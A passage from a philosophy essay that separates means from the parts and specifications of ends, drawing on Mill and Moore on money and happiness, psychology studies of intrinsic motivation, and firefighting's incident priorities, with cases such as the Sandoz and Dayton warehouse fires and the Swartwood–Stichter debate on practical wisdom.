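If the friends keep both goals and choose the comedy, the total is 3 + 3 = 6. If they keep both goals and choose cards, it is 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9, so cards are the more coherent choice. But they could also choose the comedy and give up the goal of catching up. Then the comedy supports the one remaining goal, cards and catching up are both rejected, and each conflict is between an accepted item and a rejected one. The total is 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10, which makes this the most coherent plan.

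The obvious fix is to give a goal some weight of its own. Millgram and Thagard do something like this by letting some goals have priority for reasons other than coherence. If catching up adds a weight w when the friends accept it, cards score 9 + w and win whenever w is greater than 1. But the friends then have to know how much catching up matters to them apart from how well it fits with everything else, and coherence was supposed to help them decide what matters.

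Richardson does not think of coherence as a score, and he can say that the friends would not find the third plan acceptable on reflection. That is surely right, but the answer then depends largely on their judgement on reflection. Checking for coherence can show that a specification is bad by revealing conflicts the friends had missed. It is much less useful for choosing the best specification, and will often leave several evenings equally defensible. That need not count against specification as a form of reasoning, since two bus routes can also be equally good.

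### Whether parts are a kind of means

A separate dispute is whether the constitutive relation is a special case of the means-end relation. Someone could accept everything Wiggins says about amusing evenings and still call the supper a means to such an evening. If they only preferred to use the word "means" more broadly, there would be nothing to argue about.

Candace Vogler thinks that instrumentalism is right about something, but that its defenders should look for it in the structure of actions rather than in desires and beliefs. Except for very simple ones such as blinking, actions consist of steps towards a point at which the action is finished. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vogler holds that anyone with a reason to do something has, at least almost always, a "calculative" reason, a term that covers both doing something as a step towards finishing an action and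 doing it as a part of the whole. A cook who goes on chopping nuts after finishing the salad has no such reason.

Michael Thompson also explains actions by the larger actions they belong to. In his lecture notes on Thompson, *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, Speaks (2009) gives the example "I'm breaking those eggs because I'm making an omelette", which Thompson calls a naive explanation. A sophisticated one would mention a state of mind, as in "because I want to make an omelette".

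Thompson thinks the naive form is more basic, and argues for this by imagining people who have only that form. Because the parts of an action often come one after another, a host who is giving a dinner but has not yet started on the table would have to say "I'm laying the table because I'm giving a dinner, but I'm not laying the table". To avoid the apparent contradiction, people would invent phrases such as "I'm going to", "I intend to" and "I want to". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument, these phrases show how far along an action is, and we misunderstand them if we take them to name desires or intentions that cause it.

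This works better for omelettes than for entertaining evenings. When Nadia and Paul say "We want to see the comedy", they might well be reporting that they are at an early stage of going to see it. If they want an entertaining evening but have no idea what it will be, it is harder to say what they are at an early stage of doing. Thompson could answer that they are already arranging an evening out, and that people often begin actions without knowing how they will finish them.

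His approach also counts some things as parts that most people would call means. If someone asks Nadia why she is buying tickets, she can say "we're going to the theatre", which makes the purchase look like part of going. But the purchase isn't part of the entertainment. Buying the tickets can be part of pursuing the goal without being part of achieving it, whereas watching the play is part of both. Vogler and Thompson are mostly interested in pursuit, so their accounts are compatible with distinguishing means from parts of what the friends achieve, but they don't draw that distinction.

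Anton Ford objects to a different part of the usual theory, its account of the belief that connects what a person does with what they want. In *On What Is in Front of Your Nose* (2016), he says that modern philosophers tend to describe this as a belief about how one thing leads to another, whereas for Aristotle it concerned the particular things that a person perceives. Paul may know that comedies generally cheer people up and that ticket offices sell tickets, but he still has to see that this window is the ticket office and that it is open. Ford argues that without such perceptions the modern account cannot explain how anyone acts for a reason. If he is right, beliefs about causes are not enough to explain even buying tickets. His argument leaves room for judgements such as "this is the sort of evening we meant", but it does not show whether they are judgements about means.

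How much instrumentalism claims depends on what "means" covers. If it covers only causes, then "we reason only about means" implies that Nadia and Paul could not have reasoned from the goal of entertainment to seeing a play. If it also covers parts and specifications, the claim allows that reasoning, as well as reasoning about what a good life consists in. An instrumentalist who argues for the claim in the broad sense and then draws conclusions that follow only from the narrow sense has made a mistake, which is easy to miss because the word is the same.

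Deciding what would count as achieving a goal matters less for morality than one might hope. People can reason this way about immoral goals too, as when two burglars ask what would make for a satisfying burglary. Vogler accepts that being part of a goal can give someone a reason to do something, but still concludes that a thoroughly immoral person need not be irrational, because reasons other than calculative ones are optional.

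The answer also affects what consistency requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a widely accepted requirement that people intend a particular means if they intend an end and believe they will achieve it only if they now intend that means. If the friends still have no plan at seven o'clock on Friday, this requirement obliges them at most to settle on something. It does not oblige them to choose the comedy, cards or any other particular activity, because each is optional.

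Treating parts as means can also lead people to spoil the whole. The same entry has an example from Ryan Millsap, in which Kenny wants to bake a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. He needs to bake a loaf for the display, and baking a giant one is a way to do that, but it would use up all the flour. The entry treats the loaf as a means, and the puzzle is why Kenny's reason for making the display does not become a reason for baking the giant loaf. The answer is easier to see because the loaf is also part of the display. Kenny needs a loaf that leaves enough flour for the cake, just as Nadia and Paul need a supper that ends before the curtain goes up.

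## Money, virtue and exercise: when a means becomes part of the end

Kenny's loaf was part of his display from the moment he planned it, but a sub-goal can also start out as a means and become a part later. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill argues that this happens with money. He says money is at first no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, apart from what it will buy. Yet some people come to want it for itself. Their desire to have money is often stronger than their desire to spend it, and can keep growing as they lose interest in what it could buy. Mill thinks the same can happen with power, fame and virtue. Each can begin as only a means to a person's happiness and become part of it.

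Mill needs this claim to defend utilitarianism, the view that promoting happiness is the test of right conduct. In chapter 4 he tries to show that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and people who love money for itself look like a counterexample.

1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that something is visible is that people see it.
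2. Each person desires their own happiness, so happiness is desirable as an end.
3. If people desire nothing else as an end, happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.
4. Some people desire money, fame or virtue for itself.
5. Whatever people desire for itself, they desire as part of their happiness.
6. So people desire nothing that is neither a part of happiness nor a means to it.
7. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

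Step 4 seems to show that people desire things other than happiness as ends, and step 5 avoids that result by calling those things "part" of happiness. A miser who wanted happiness and, separately, money would have two ends, but he has only one if having money is part of the happiness he wants. Similarly, a cellist's ambitions to play the cello line and to give the concert are related, because playing the line is part of giving the concert. Mill says the same about music and health, which people enjoy without any history of using them to get something else. He thinks nobody wants music as a means to some further thing called happiness.

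Mill explains by association how a means becomes part of the end. Money has helped the miser get nearly everything he wanted, so he comes to take pleasure in money itself. Power and fame also give some immediate pleasure of their own. Virtue, according to Mill, first attracts people because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain, but they can come to love it as strongly as anything else.

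Mill doesn't welcome all these changes equally. He thinks people who love money, power or fame for its own sake often harm others, whereas people who love virtue for its own sake benefit them. He therefore wants utilitarians to encourage the love of virtue as much as they can and to tolerate the other desires within limits. This is slightly odd, because the reason for wanting people to stop treating virtue as a means is that they will then do more for the general happiness.

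### Coins and feelings

G. E. Moore called Mill's argument "contemptible nonsense" in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903) about the view that pleasure alone is good as an end. One of his objections, to step 1, is that "visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means worth desiring, and people can desire bad things. This objection is strong, but it leaves open whether Mill was right about what people want, which is the subject of steps 4 to 6.

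Moore also objects to the word "part". Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain. If money is part of happiness, Moore says, then the coins themselves must be part of somebody's pleasant feelings, which he finds as absurd as saying that a cab-horse is indistinguishable from St Paul's Cathedral. He thinks Mill contradicted himself by saying both that money is desirable only as a means and that people desire it for itself, and then tried to resolve the contradiction by treating a means to an end as the same thing as a part of that end. A hedonist cannot consistently do this, because hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only end and everything else is at best a means.

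That accusation is only partly fair. Mill says that a means can become a part of happiness, not that being a means and being a part are the same thing. Someone might join a choir to meet people and find, two years later, that singing is one of the things they most want to do in life. But Moore is right that Mill's claim shifts. Mill starts the chapter by saying that everything other than happiness is desirable only as a means, and by the end he says it may be desirable as a part of happiness instead.

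There is a good reply to the objection that a coin cannot be part of a feeling. A miser wants to have coins, not just for them to exist, and Mill himself writes that "mere possession" of money makes such a person happy, or that the person thinks it would. On this reading, having money, or perhaps making it, is the part of happiness, just as playing music or listening to it is.

But having money is not a feeling either. Suppose the miser's banker steals everything and sends him forged statements, which he reads every month with the same delight as before. If he has lost part of his happiness, then happiness includes more than pleasure and the absence of pain, and Mill has given up the definition that made him a hedonist. If he has lost none of it, then only the delight was ever part of his happiness. The money caused that delight, as the forgeries do now, and it is hard to see in what sense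 he wanted the money for itself.

Mill's text can support either answer. He says that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because being conscious of having it is a pleasure, or being conscious of lacking it is a pain. That suggests that only the feeling counts. But he also gives music as an example of a pleasure, in the everyday sense in which gardening can be one of someone's pleasures. A pleasure in this sense is the thing a person enjoys, and such things could easily be parts of happiness.

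A hedonist could adopt the everyday sense and say that what is good is enjoying things one really has or does. This is probably the best defence of Mill, but it implies that two people whose lives feel exactly the same could differ in how happy they are, because one has the money and the other has forged bank statements. Many hedonists hold their view because they think that only what a life feels like can matter to the person living it.

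Mill could also drop hedonism and treat happiness as including everything a person wants for itself, which would bring him close to the inclusive reading of Aristotle. But step 5 would then risk becoming empty as a claim about human psychology, because no desire could be a counterexample to it. If a soldier expects to die saving his comrades, for example, their survival would count as part of his happiness simply because he wants it for itself. Mill plainly meant step 5 as an empirical claim, since he calls it "a question of fact and experience", to be settled by observing ourselves and other people.

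Mill also thought that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same thing. Moore separates them with the example of a glass of port. The idea of drinking the port pleases him now, and this pleasure helps cause his desire, but he desires the port. He adds that if he wanted only pleasure, he might as easily take wormwood. This argument is weak, since someone who wanted only pleasure would still choose the port if they believed it was more pleasant. Moore's distinction still seems right, and it makes better sense of the miser than Mill's own account does. Thinking about his money pleases the miser, which helps explain why he wants it, but it doesn't follow that pleasure is what he wants.

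### Means-ends fusion

Psychologists have since studied something close to the change Mill described. *A structural model of intrinsic motivation* (Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, 2018) starts from the usual idea that people are intrinsically motivated when they see an activity as its own end. It proposes that this happens when they perceive the activity and its goal as fused, and that fusion comes in degrees. Fusion should be stronger when the activity and goal are repeatedly paired, when neither is connected to much else, when the two are similar, and when the person reaches the goal soon after doing the activity.

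In *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, Fishbach and Woolley give the example of a stroll in the park. Someone out for a stroll will find it odd to be asked why, because they are strolling in order to stroll. Someone crossing the same park to get to work, and watching their pace to avoid arriving sweaty, can answer easily. On this theory, whether an activity is its own end depends on how the person sees it, so almost any activity could become one, including the pursuit of money. A gambler finds it exciting to try to win money, and an employee can become absorbed in chasing a bonus.

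Repeated pairing is more or less Mill's association, but the condition about unshared connections fits him less well. Mill thought that people love money so intensely because they associate it with all the things they want, whereas on the fusion theory a means to many different goals should be only loosely tied to each of them. An experiment from 1973 that Fishbach and Woolley describe provides some evidence for the theory on this point. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett gave children who liked drawing a "Good Player" award for it. Once the children no longer expected an award, they drew much less. They had drawn for its own sake, and drawing had come to look like a way of winning awards, which is Mill's process in reverse. Perhaps money is an exception to the theory, or perhaps misers are attached to something narrower than money, such as watching a total go up.

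Woolley and Fishbach tested timing most directly in *It's about time* (2018), which reports five studies comparing immediate rewards with delayed ones. An earlier bonus made people enjoy an experimental task more. In one of the studies, earlier rewards improved people's experience of the activity but did not change how important they thought its outcome was.

In *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with 87 students at South China Normal University. The students read an extract from a Chinese translation of the *Meditations* and answered questions about it. They then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate their interest and enjoyment, and whether they would choose to carry on. Everyone received the same basic payment. One group of 29 also expected an extra 5 yuan as soon as they finished, another 29 expected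 it three days later, and the rest expected no extra. The average ratings were as follows.

| Extra payment | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 5.15 |
| After three days | 4.41 |
| None | 3.77 |

The first two groups differed by about half a standard deviation, a fair-sized effect for moving a very small payment by three days. The ratings of the delayed and unpaid groups did not differ significantly.

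The students may have mistaken their pleasure about the money for interest in the book. To check, Liu and colleagues brought 58 students back after three days for a second reading. By then the immediate group had received their bonus and expected nothing more, while the delayed group were about to receive theirs. If pleasure at the coming money explained the ratings, the delayed group should now have rated the reading higher. But the immediate group still gave it the higher rating, by 5.18 to 4.41. This result is fragile because the 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.01 to 1.53, barely excludes zero. The researchers did not think the result completely ruled out the mistake.

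The result is also slightly awkward for the fusion theory. During the second reading, the delayed group was the one with a reward coming right afterwards, so on that theory we might expect them to enjoy it more. The most likely explanation is that the first group's liking for the book carried over from the first session. If so, the experiment modestly supports Mill, because an interest that began with a payment outlasted it, at least for three days. In a third study, the researchers varied the size and timing of the bonus separately, and timing still had its own effect.

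In one study that Fishbach and Woolley report, people rated their New Year's resolutions in January. Two months later, those who had enjoyed pursuing a resolution were more likely to have kept it, while its long-run importance to them did not significantly predict whether they had. In another study, gym-goers who chose the weight-lifting exercise they most enjoyed did about 50% more repetitions than those who chose the one they thought most effective. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* (2025) takes up the same idea, that people abandon resolutions partly because they lack intrinsic motivation. It says people have this motivation when they cannot separate pursuing a goal from the benefits of pursuing it, either mentally or in time.

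Two things can be inseparable without one being part of the other. The students' reading was never part of being paid, however closely the payment followed it. Moore makes a similar point about pleasure and the consciousness of pleasure later in his chapter on hedonism. If we could never get one without the other, it would make no practical difference which we aimed at, but we could still ask which was good in itself.

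### Enjoying an activity, wanting it for itself, and its being a part

Feeling that an activity is its own reward, wanting to do it for its own sake, and its being part of a higher-order goal are different things that are easily confused. Suppose Leila takes up running for her health and lets herself listen to a gripping audiobook only while she runs. Katherine Milkman and colleagues gave gym-goers a similar rule in a 2014 study, and they exercised more. Leila now looks forward to her runs, but if her doctor told her that running did nothing for her health, she would stop running and listen to the book at home. She enjoys running without wanting it for itself, and her runs improve her health but are not part of it.

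Next she enters a marathon. The twenty-third mile is miserable, and nobody would choose it for its own sake, but it is as much a part of running a marathon as the first. Years later she has a bad knee, and running does her more harm than good. She thinks her life would go better if she could give it up, but she still wants to run for its own sake. Running is then a final goal of hers, but it is doubtful whether it is part of anything else she is trying to achieve.

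Mill's step 5 fails in cases like the last one. He infers that whatever someone wants for itself is part of their happiness, but Leila with her bad knee seems to be an exception. The fusion theory could lead to a similar mistake. Fishbach and Woolley suggest that people become addicted to opioids when they can no longer separate the medicine from feeling well. That may be a good account of addiction, but it would be strange to conclude that the drug had become part of the patient's recovery.

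The usual measures do not show which of the three a study has found. Questions such as "How much did you enjoy the content in this article?" measure the feeling. Researchers also watch whether people carry on once the session is over and nobody is paying them, which is better evidence of what they want for its own sake. But someone who stays to find the last difference between two pictures may just want to finish the puzzle. The searching is then part of finishing, and they need not want it for its own sake. Mill noticed that people can also keep doing something from habit after they have stopped wanting it, so a person who keeps going to the gym may no longer have any of the desires that took them there.

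A researcher would have to ask what someone would count as achieving their goal to find out whether an activity is part of it. For example, the researcher could ask Leila whether a pill that improved her heart and lungs as much as running does would give her everything she runs for. When she first took up running, she would have said yes. Someone whose goal was to lead an active life would say no, even if they disliked running.

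Blaine Fowers and colleagues have come closest to asking about this. In *Constitutive and instrumental goal orientations* (2010), Fowers, Mollica and Procacci asked people about their own goals and measured two ways of approaching them. In an instrumental orientation the means and the end are separable, while in a constitutive one they are inherently related. The study also measured hedonic well-being, which is roughly feeling good, and eudaimonic well-being, which is living well or meaningfully and is named after Aristotle's *eudaimonia*.

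The researchers expected a constitutive orientation to go with both eudaimonic and hedonic well-being, and an instrumental orientation to go only with hedonic well-being. They predicted that people with a constitutive orientation would identify personally with their activities, which would account for their eudaimonic well-being, while enjoyment would link an instrumental orientation to hedonic well-being. They tested this with structural equation modelling, which checks whether a proposed pattern of influences fits the correlations in the data. The results supported two separate pathways, with strong links through identification in one and enjoyment in the other.

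A good fit does not show the direction of influence. People who already find their lives meaningful may be more inclined to see what they do as inseparable from their goals. An orientation is also a general tendency, so a high score does not show whether a particular activity is part of a particular goal. Still, enjoying an activity and identifying with it played different roles, which is a reason not to use one as a measure of the other.

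The study also found that the two orientations were independent, so scoring high on one did not mean scoring low on the other. *What Makes Goals Choiceworthy?* (Fowers, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) suggests how this might look in practice. It reports interviews with 11 graduates hired by Teach for America, which places teachers in under-privileged American schools. Each graduate was interviewed three times over four months. The group was small and not typical, because Fowers and colleagues chose people who had committed two years to the programme and so had probably thought about their goals. The graduates gave several reasons for each goal, often of quite different kinds. Fowers and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by David Yeager and Matthew Bundick, in which about two thirds of adolescents gave more than one type of reason for wanting a particular job. If people usually hold their goals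 this way, asking them whether they run for health or for its own sake will often make them leave out some of their reasons.

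## Firefighting: which goals make up success at a fire

Firefighters start from a written list of what counts as success, whereas runners like Leila have to work this out for themselves. Most American fire departments follow three "incident priorities": life safety, incident stabilisation and property conservation. In *Strategy and Tactics for Initial Company Operations* (2016), the US Fire Administration (USFA) teaches newly promoted officers that these priorities define the department's mission, and that every strategy and tactic has to fall within that mission.

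Young (2026), in *Understanding the 4th Incident Priority & How Departments Can Add it*, describes what usually comes under each heading:

- Life safety covers getting the public out of danger and looking after firefighters, other emergency workers and onlookers.
- Incident stabilisation covers putting the fire out, stopping fire and water damage from spreading, treating the injured and containing hazardous materials.
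- Property conservation covers ventilation (letting out smoke and heat), limiting water damage, salvage (protecting belongings) and overhaul (opening up walls and ceilings to find hidden fire).

The three priorities are ranked by importance. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), in *Overall Priorities*, tells trainees that the priorities are not a set of steps and that crews often work on all three at once.

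An older list looks more like a set of steps. It comes from Lloyd Layman, who ran the US Coast Guard's firefighting school during the Second World War. Carlson, in *Lloyd Layman's Theory*, calls him the father of the tactical scheme that most North American fire departments use in whole or in part. Layman's sequence is rescue, exposures (nearby buildings that the fire might reach), confinement, extinguishment and overhaul. Ventilation and salvage can come at any point. USFA still teaches all seven as strategies for carrying out the mission.

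Neither list separates means from parts. In USFA's example of a fire in a block of garden apartments, the chart of who does what puts a ventilation group next to a group protecting nearby buildings. This suits a chart meant to organise about 38 people, but it does not show which jobs are worth doing only because they help with something else.

### An ordinary house fire

Suppose a pan of oil catches fire at night in the kitchen of a two-storey house, while Rosa and her son are asleep upstairs. A fire crew connects a hose to a hydrant, opens windows to let out smoke, stops the fire from spreading beyond the kitchen, brings Rosa and her son down the stairs and puts the fire out.

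Securing water is a means, because a crew with an excellent water supply has achieved nothing it came for if the house burns down with Rosa and her son inside. Ventilating is also a means, because it helps people upstairs to breathe and firefighters to see. It can feed the fire with fresh air, so an officer may doubt whether it will help, but that is a doubt about cause and effect. Opening the windows only helps to clear the house of smoke. A house free of smoke is part of what the owner wants back, which may be why Young lists ventilation under property conservation.

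The safety of Rosa and her son is part of success. If the crew saves them and the house then burns to the ground, the crew has still achieved some of what it came to do, and most people would say the most important part. Strictly speaking, getting them out is only the usual means of making them safe. In a tall block of flats, for example, people several floors away from a small fire may be safer if they stay where they are.

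Confining the fire to the kitchen is both a part of success and a means to saving lives. Even if the crew knew that the house was empty, it would still want to save the living room, so confining the fire is worth something apart from saving lives. If the house were due to be demolished in the morning, saving the living room wouldn't matter, but the crew would still need to keep the fire away from the stairs to protect anyone on the floor above. At Rosa's house both reasons apply. Fire Engineering's *Chief Has Many Areas of Concern At Single-Family Residential Fires* lists the same seven jobs as Layman's scheme and stresses an immediate, aggressive attack on the fire. Such an attack can protect people upstairs before anyone reaches them.

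Overhaul involves both kinds of relation. Pulling down a ceiling to look for embers is a means to putting out the fire, but putting out the embers is part of putting out the fire, because a fire still burning inside a ceiling is not out.

Putting out the fire is harder to classify. If some paper were burning in a metal bin in the middle of a concrete yard, with someone watching it, there would be little reason to put it out. This suggests that firefighters want a fire out because of the harm it would otherwise do. If so, their higher-order goal is to limit that harm, and extinguishing the fire is a means to it. Many people, though, would say the higher-order goal is simply to put out the fire, in which case extinguishing it is the whole of success. At Rosa's house the crew would do the same things on either view, so they don't need to choose.

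A crew's priority can change while the goals that make up success stay the same. In *Four-Phase Incident Action Planning*, Reardon describes a crew that finds a pan smoking on a stove and carries it outside. Within a minute, Reardon says, the priority shifts from life safety to property conservation. The safety of the people in the house is still part of success, but the crew has secured it and can turn to conserving property.

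### Whether crew safety is part of success

Crew safety is at least an enabling condition, because badly injured firefighters cannot carry anyone downstairs. Suppose the crew saves Rosa, her son and the house, and then a ceiling falls and kills a firefighter who is packing up. The crew no longer needed that firefighter to achieve its other goals, yet nobody would call the night a complete success. Crew safety therefore also seems to be part of success, which fits with how Young includes firefighters under life safety.

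Crew safety is part of success at a fire, even though it may seem absurd to say that a crew that never leaves the station has achieved some of its goal by staying safe. In the notation from the quartet example, the c for crew safety is already at its maximum when the alarm sounds, and going to the fire can only lower it or leave it unchanged. A crew that stays in the station preserves this part but adds nothing, and people judge a crew by what it adds. Similarly, the house next door is undamaged when the crew sets out, and keeping it undamaged is plainly part of success.

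Crew safety might instead be a limit on what firefighters may do. It would then rule out some ways of achieving the c's rather than being one of them. Some safety rules work like this. An incident's safety officer can stop work that puts firefighters in immediate danger, and American workplace rules generally require two firefighters to wait outside a burning building while two others work inside. But this "two in, two out" rule has an exception for emergency rescues, which an absolute limit would not have. The exception makes more sense if crew safety is a part of success that can compete with other parts, and departments protect it with firm rules because officers might neglect it under pressure.

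### Letting a fire burn

Early on 1 November 1986, a warehouse owned by the chemical company Sandoz caught fire at Schweizerhalle, near Basel. It held about 1,350 tonnes of chemicals, many of them pesticides. Firefighters put the fire out within hours, using thousands of cubic metres of water. The site could not hold that much water, and the runoff carried roughly 30 tonnes of chemicals into the Rhine, along with enough dye to turn the river red. The pollution killed eels along some 400 kilometres of the river.

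Nobody died in the fire, and it was out by morning, but few people remember it as a success. The run-off did far more lasting harm than the smoke. It is harder to say whether the firefighters should have let the warehouse burn, since a city was nearby and they could not be sure what was in the smoke. The following May, a Sherwin-Williams paint warehouse caught fire in Dayton, Ohio, above the aquifer that supplied the city's drinking water. This time officials let it burn, because hosing it down could have washed paint and solvents into the ground.

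The officials in Dayton seem to have kept the higher-order goal of limiting harm and dropped putting the fire out, a means that would have worked against that goal. But none of the three priorities mentions rivers or drinking water, so perhaps clean water was a new part of the goal.

If Basel's firefighters had known in 1985 what the run-off would do to the Rhine, they would surely have called such a fire a disaster, however quickly they put it out. In that case, a living river was already part of what they wanted, and the Sandoz fire only led people to spell out their higher-order goal without changing it. Here the instrumentalist's claim that people discover what they wanted all along is convincing.

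Forest fires are a harder case because burning can do good. From 1935 the US Forest Service aimed to control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after someone reported it. But many forests in the western United States had adapted to frequent small fires. When crews put these out, dead wood and young trees built up and fed larger ones. In 1972 Yosemite National Park began to let lightning fires burn under supervision in the Illilouette Creek basin. The forest there has become patchier, and new fires often stop when they reach recently burned ground.

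A crew that promptly put out every fire in the basin would now be failing, because the park's managers want to limit fire's harm but also want some of its effects. The higher-order goal of firefighting therefore changed. But for the park, firefighting had always been only a sub-goal of looking after the forest, and that goal remained. Its specification changed, since a patchier forest would not satisfy someone who wanted to keep the same trees standing.

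Managers can also change their approach during a fire. On 4 July 2025, lightning started the Dragon Bravo fire on the North Rim of the Grand Canyon. Managers at first tried to keep the fire within chosen boundaries rather than put it out as fast as possible. About a week later, strong winds drove it across those boundaries, and it destroyed the Grand Canyon Lodge and dozens of other buildings. When managers switched to putting the fire out, their higher-order goal of protecting people and buildings stayed the same.

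Someone who criticises their original decision might mean that they misjudged the wind. That would be a mistake about means, and better weather records could settle whether they made it. Or the critic might think that they should not have wanted any of that forest to burn, which is a disagreement about what success consists in, and weather records could not settle it.

### Firefighting as a model for wisdom

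Philosophers have used firefighting to explain practical wisdom, the ability to make reliably good decisions about how to live, all things considered. Swartwood, in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill*, argues that wisdom is the same kind of achievement as expertise in firefighting:

1. Wise people understand how to conduct themselves. They can tell what a situation calls for and how to overcome obstacles in themselves, such as fear.
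2. Decisions about how to live are complex and hard to carry out.
3. In real people, understanding how to act in a field like that almost certainly consists of five abilities. These are judging quickly by intuition, deliberating, knowing when to do which, managing one's own feelings and motives, and improving all of these through practice.
4. Expert decision-making skill in such fields, including firefighting, consists of the same five abilities.
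5. So wisdom is an expert skill.

Swartwood says that experts recognise "success reasons". An expert has a success reason to do something if it would "achieve, or contribute to achieving" the goals that constitute success in the field. This definition covers both parts of success and means to it. Bringing Rosa downstairs achieves one of those goals, and connecting the hose contributes to achieving several. Swartwood does not need to separate the two here, because experts have to recognise both kinds of reason.

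The difference matters more when Swartwood answers an objection. The objection is that firefighters only look for means to a fixed goal, putting out fires, whereas wise people also have to work out what their ends amount to. For example, someone who discovers that their dying brother's wife has been unfaithful has to decide whether it would be kinder to tell him or to spare him. Swartwood replies that firefighters do this too. Their goals, such as keeping themselves and the public safe and protecting property, together constitute the "supreme end" of combating fires well. When these goals compete, he says, an expert has to specify which of them constitutes the supreme end in that situation.

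That reply is mistaken because parts of a goal are different from specifications of it. Telling the brother and sparing him are rival specifications of kindness, so if one is kind in this case, the other is not. Saving Rosa and saving her living room, however, are both parts of combating the fire well. If the crew only has time to save Rosa, saving the living room is still part of success, and losing it is a real loss. Choosing between them means setting priorities, which need not involve rethinking what success is. Dayton would have been a better example, because officials there had to ask whether putting the fire out would count as combating it well.

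Matt Stichter accepts much of Swartwood's account of expertise but denies that it captures wisdom. He thinks that virtues such as kindness are skills, and that wisdom guides them. In *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue* (2015), he argues that the end of a skill is essentially fixed, as winning is in chess. An expert tennis player who misses a match to help the victims of a car accident has judged the value of tennis well, but that does not make her a better player. In *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills*, Stichter applies this to Swartwood's example of firefighting, which has several fixed goals. Firefighters can balance these goals without asking whether they are worth pursuing or how they fit into a good life.

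Stichter (2020), in *Critical Reflection on a Flourishing Life*, distinguishes higher-order goals from lower-order ones. People need lower-order goals when a higher-order goal is too complex to achieve in one step or too abstract to act on. For example, someone who wants to become a philosopher might aim to apply to graduate school. Stichter also distinguishes lower-order goals that are means to a higher-order goal from those that constitute it. He says that firefighters' goals constitute the higher-order goal of "combating fires well", and that virtues are related to living well in the same way.

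He then borrows a psychological model that divides the pursuit of a goal into four phases:

| Phase | What the person does | Stichter's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses a goal | Goal setting |
| 2 | Plans how to achieve it | Goal striving |
| 3 | Acts | Goal striving |
| 4 | Evaluates the result and the goal | Goal setting |

A firefighter deciding between rescuing someone and controlling the fire is in phase 3 and is not wondering "do firefighters really need to save lives", though Stichter allows that someone might wonder about such things after a difficult day. He thinks wisdom belongs to phases 1 and 4, when people reflect on what living well consists in and whether their other goals are compatible with it.

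Stichter is right that a firefighter can be an expert without much reflection of this kind. Swartwood accepts that an expert firefighter could use the same understanding to start destructive fires, whereas a wise person could not use wisdom for bad ends. Neither point affects his argument for the five abilities, which depends on how complex and demanding the decisions are, not on who sets the goals.

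### Swartwood's later answer

Swartwood, in *Practice for Wisdom*, replies to Stichter with the example of teaching. New teachers may simply accept that their job is to get students through standardised tests. Expert teachers need to have worked out whether to aim at that or at skills, academic habits or character traits. If teaching is a skill, at least one skill involves setting ends as well as pursuing them.

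Nobody can improve a skill without feedback, and Stichter doubts that people can practise setting ends for living well as a whole and get feedback on it. The target is so vague, and the results of changing one's priorities may take years to appear. Swartwood responds with a method he calls case-based critical reflection, in which people test their general values against particular cases.

Swartwood's main example is Mohandas Gandhi, who was committed to nonviolence but approved the painless killing of a calf that was in agony and beyond treatment. A critic objected that nobody has the right to take life. Gandhi pointed out that people kill mosquitoes with disinfectant and would be grateful to anyone who killed a man with a sword who was murdering everyone he met. If we approve of those killings, nonviolence cannot require an absolute ban on killing. According to Swartwood, such reflection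 can show what a value requires in a particular case, how several values fit together, and whether to give a value up.

Swartwood uses teachers as his example, but firefighters also reflect on what their job consists of. Iowa State College's *Practical Salvage Suggestions for the Fire Department*, an undated leaflet, describes a time when salvage was only just gaining recognition as one of a fire department's functions. Before that, a crew could put out a fire, leave the furniture soaked and think it had done its whole job.

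Young now proposes a fourth priority, helping people after the fire. This would mean explaining what to do next, securing the building and finding them somewhere to stay, and preventing further harm, such as children getting hurt in the ruins. Young works for 1-800-BOARDUP, which sells this kind of help, so he is hardly disinterested. But he also says that many firefighters ask whether their job ends when the fire is out. That question is about which goals make up success, and it would be odd to say that the experts who think hardest about it aren't firefighting when they do.

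Stichter could reply that deciding whether to help residents afterwards is different from deciding what place firefighting should have in a good life. A chief might decide very well about the residents and still neglect her own family for the job. This is a fair point, but it makes firefighting look more like living well than Stichter suggests. He thinks the role of wisdom is to reflect on what living well consists in, and reflecting on what combating fires well consists in is the counterpart of that in firefighting.

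Firefighting still differs from living well because it serves a wider goal. A chief who is unsure whether salvage is part of the job can ask what the community needs from its fire department. Yosemite's managers could also consult a wider goal, and they could watch how fire affected the forest over decades. Someone who is unsure whether friendship is part of living well has no wider goal to consult. They may not even start with a list of goals, as every new fire officer does after learning the three priorities. *Cultivating Practical Wisdom* (Swartwood, 2013) considers whether wise people deliberate with a comprehensive picture of the good life at all.

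Critical reflection is supposed to provide feedback without such a goal, by showing people where their judgements conflict. It can do that, as it did for Gandhi's critic, but the critic could also have restored consistency by condemning disinfectant. The method therefore has the same weakness as the friends' search for the most coherent evening.

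## A burning house: how parts and means should be ranked

Once firefighters know which goals make up success, they still have to decide how much each one matters. Most American departments rank life safety above incident stabilisation, and incident stabilisation above property. An officer could turn that ranking into a scorecard by giving each priority points. But stabilising an incident mostly means stopping a fire, and people usually want a fire stopped to protect lives and property.

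The decision analyst Ralph Keeney gives a rule for such cases in *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers. He says that people comparing plans should score them only on fundamental objectives, such as life and health, which matter to the decision-maker in themselves. Means objectives matter only because they help to achieve fundamental ones, so he calls scoring them as well "double counting".

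In Keeney's oil pipeline example, following safety procedures helps ensure sound construction, which prevents accidents and so saves lives. A company that gave points for all four goals would count the same saved life four times.

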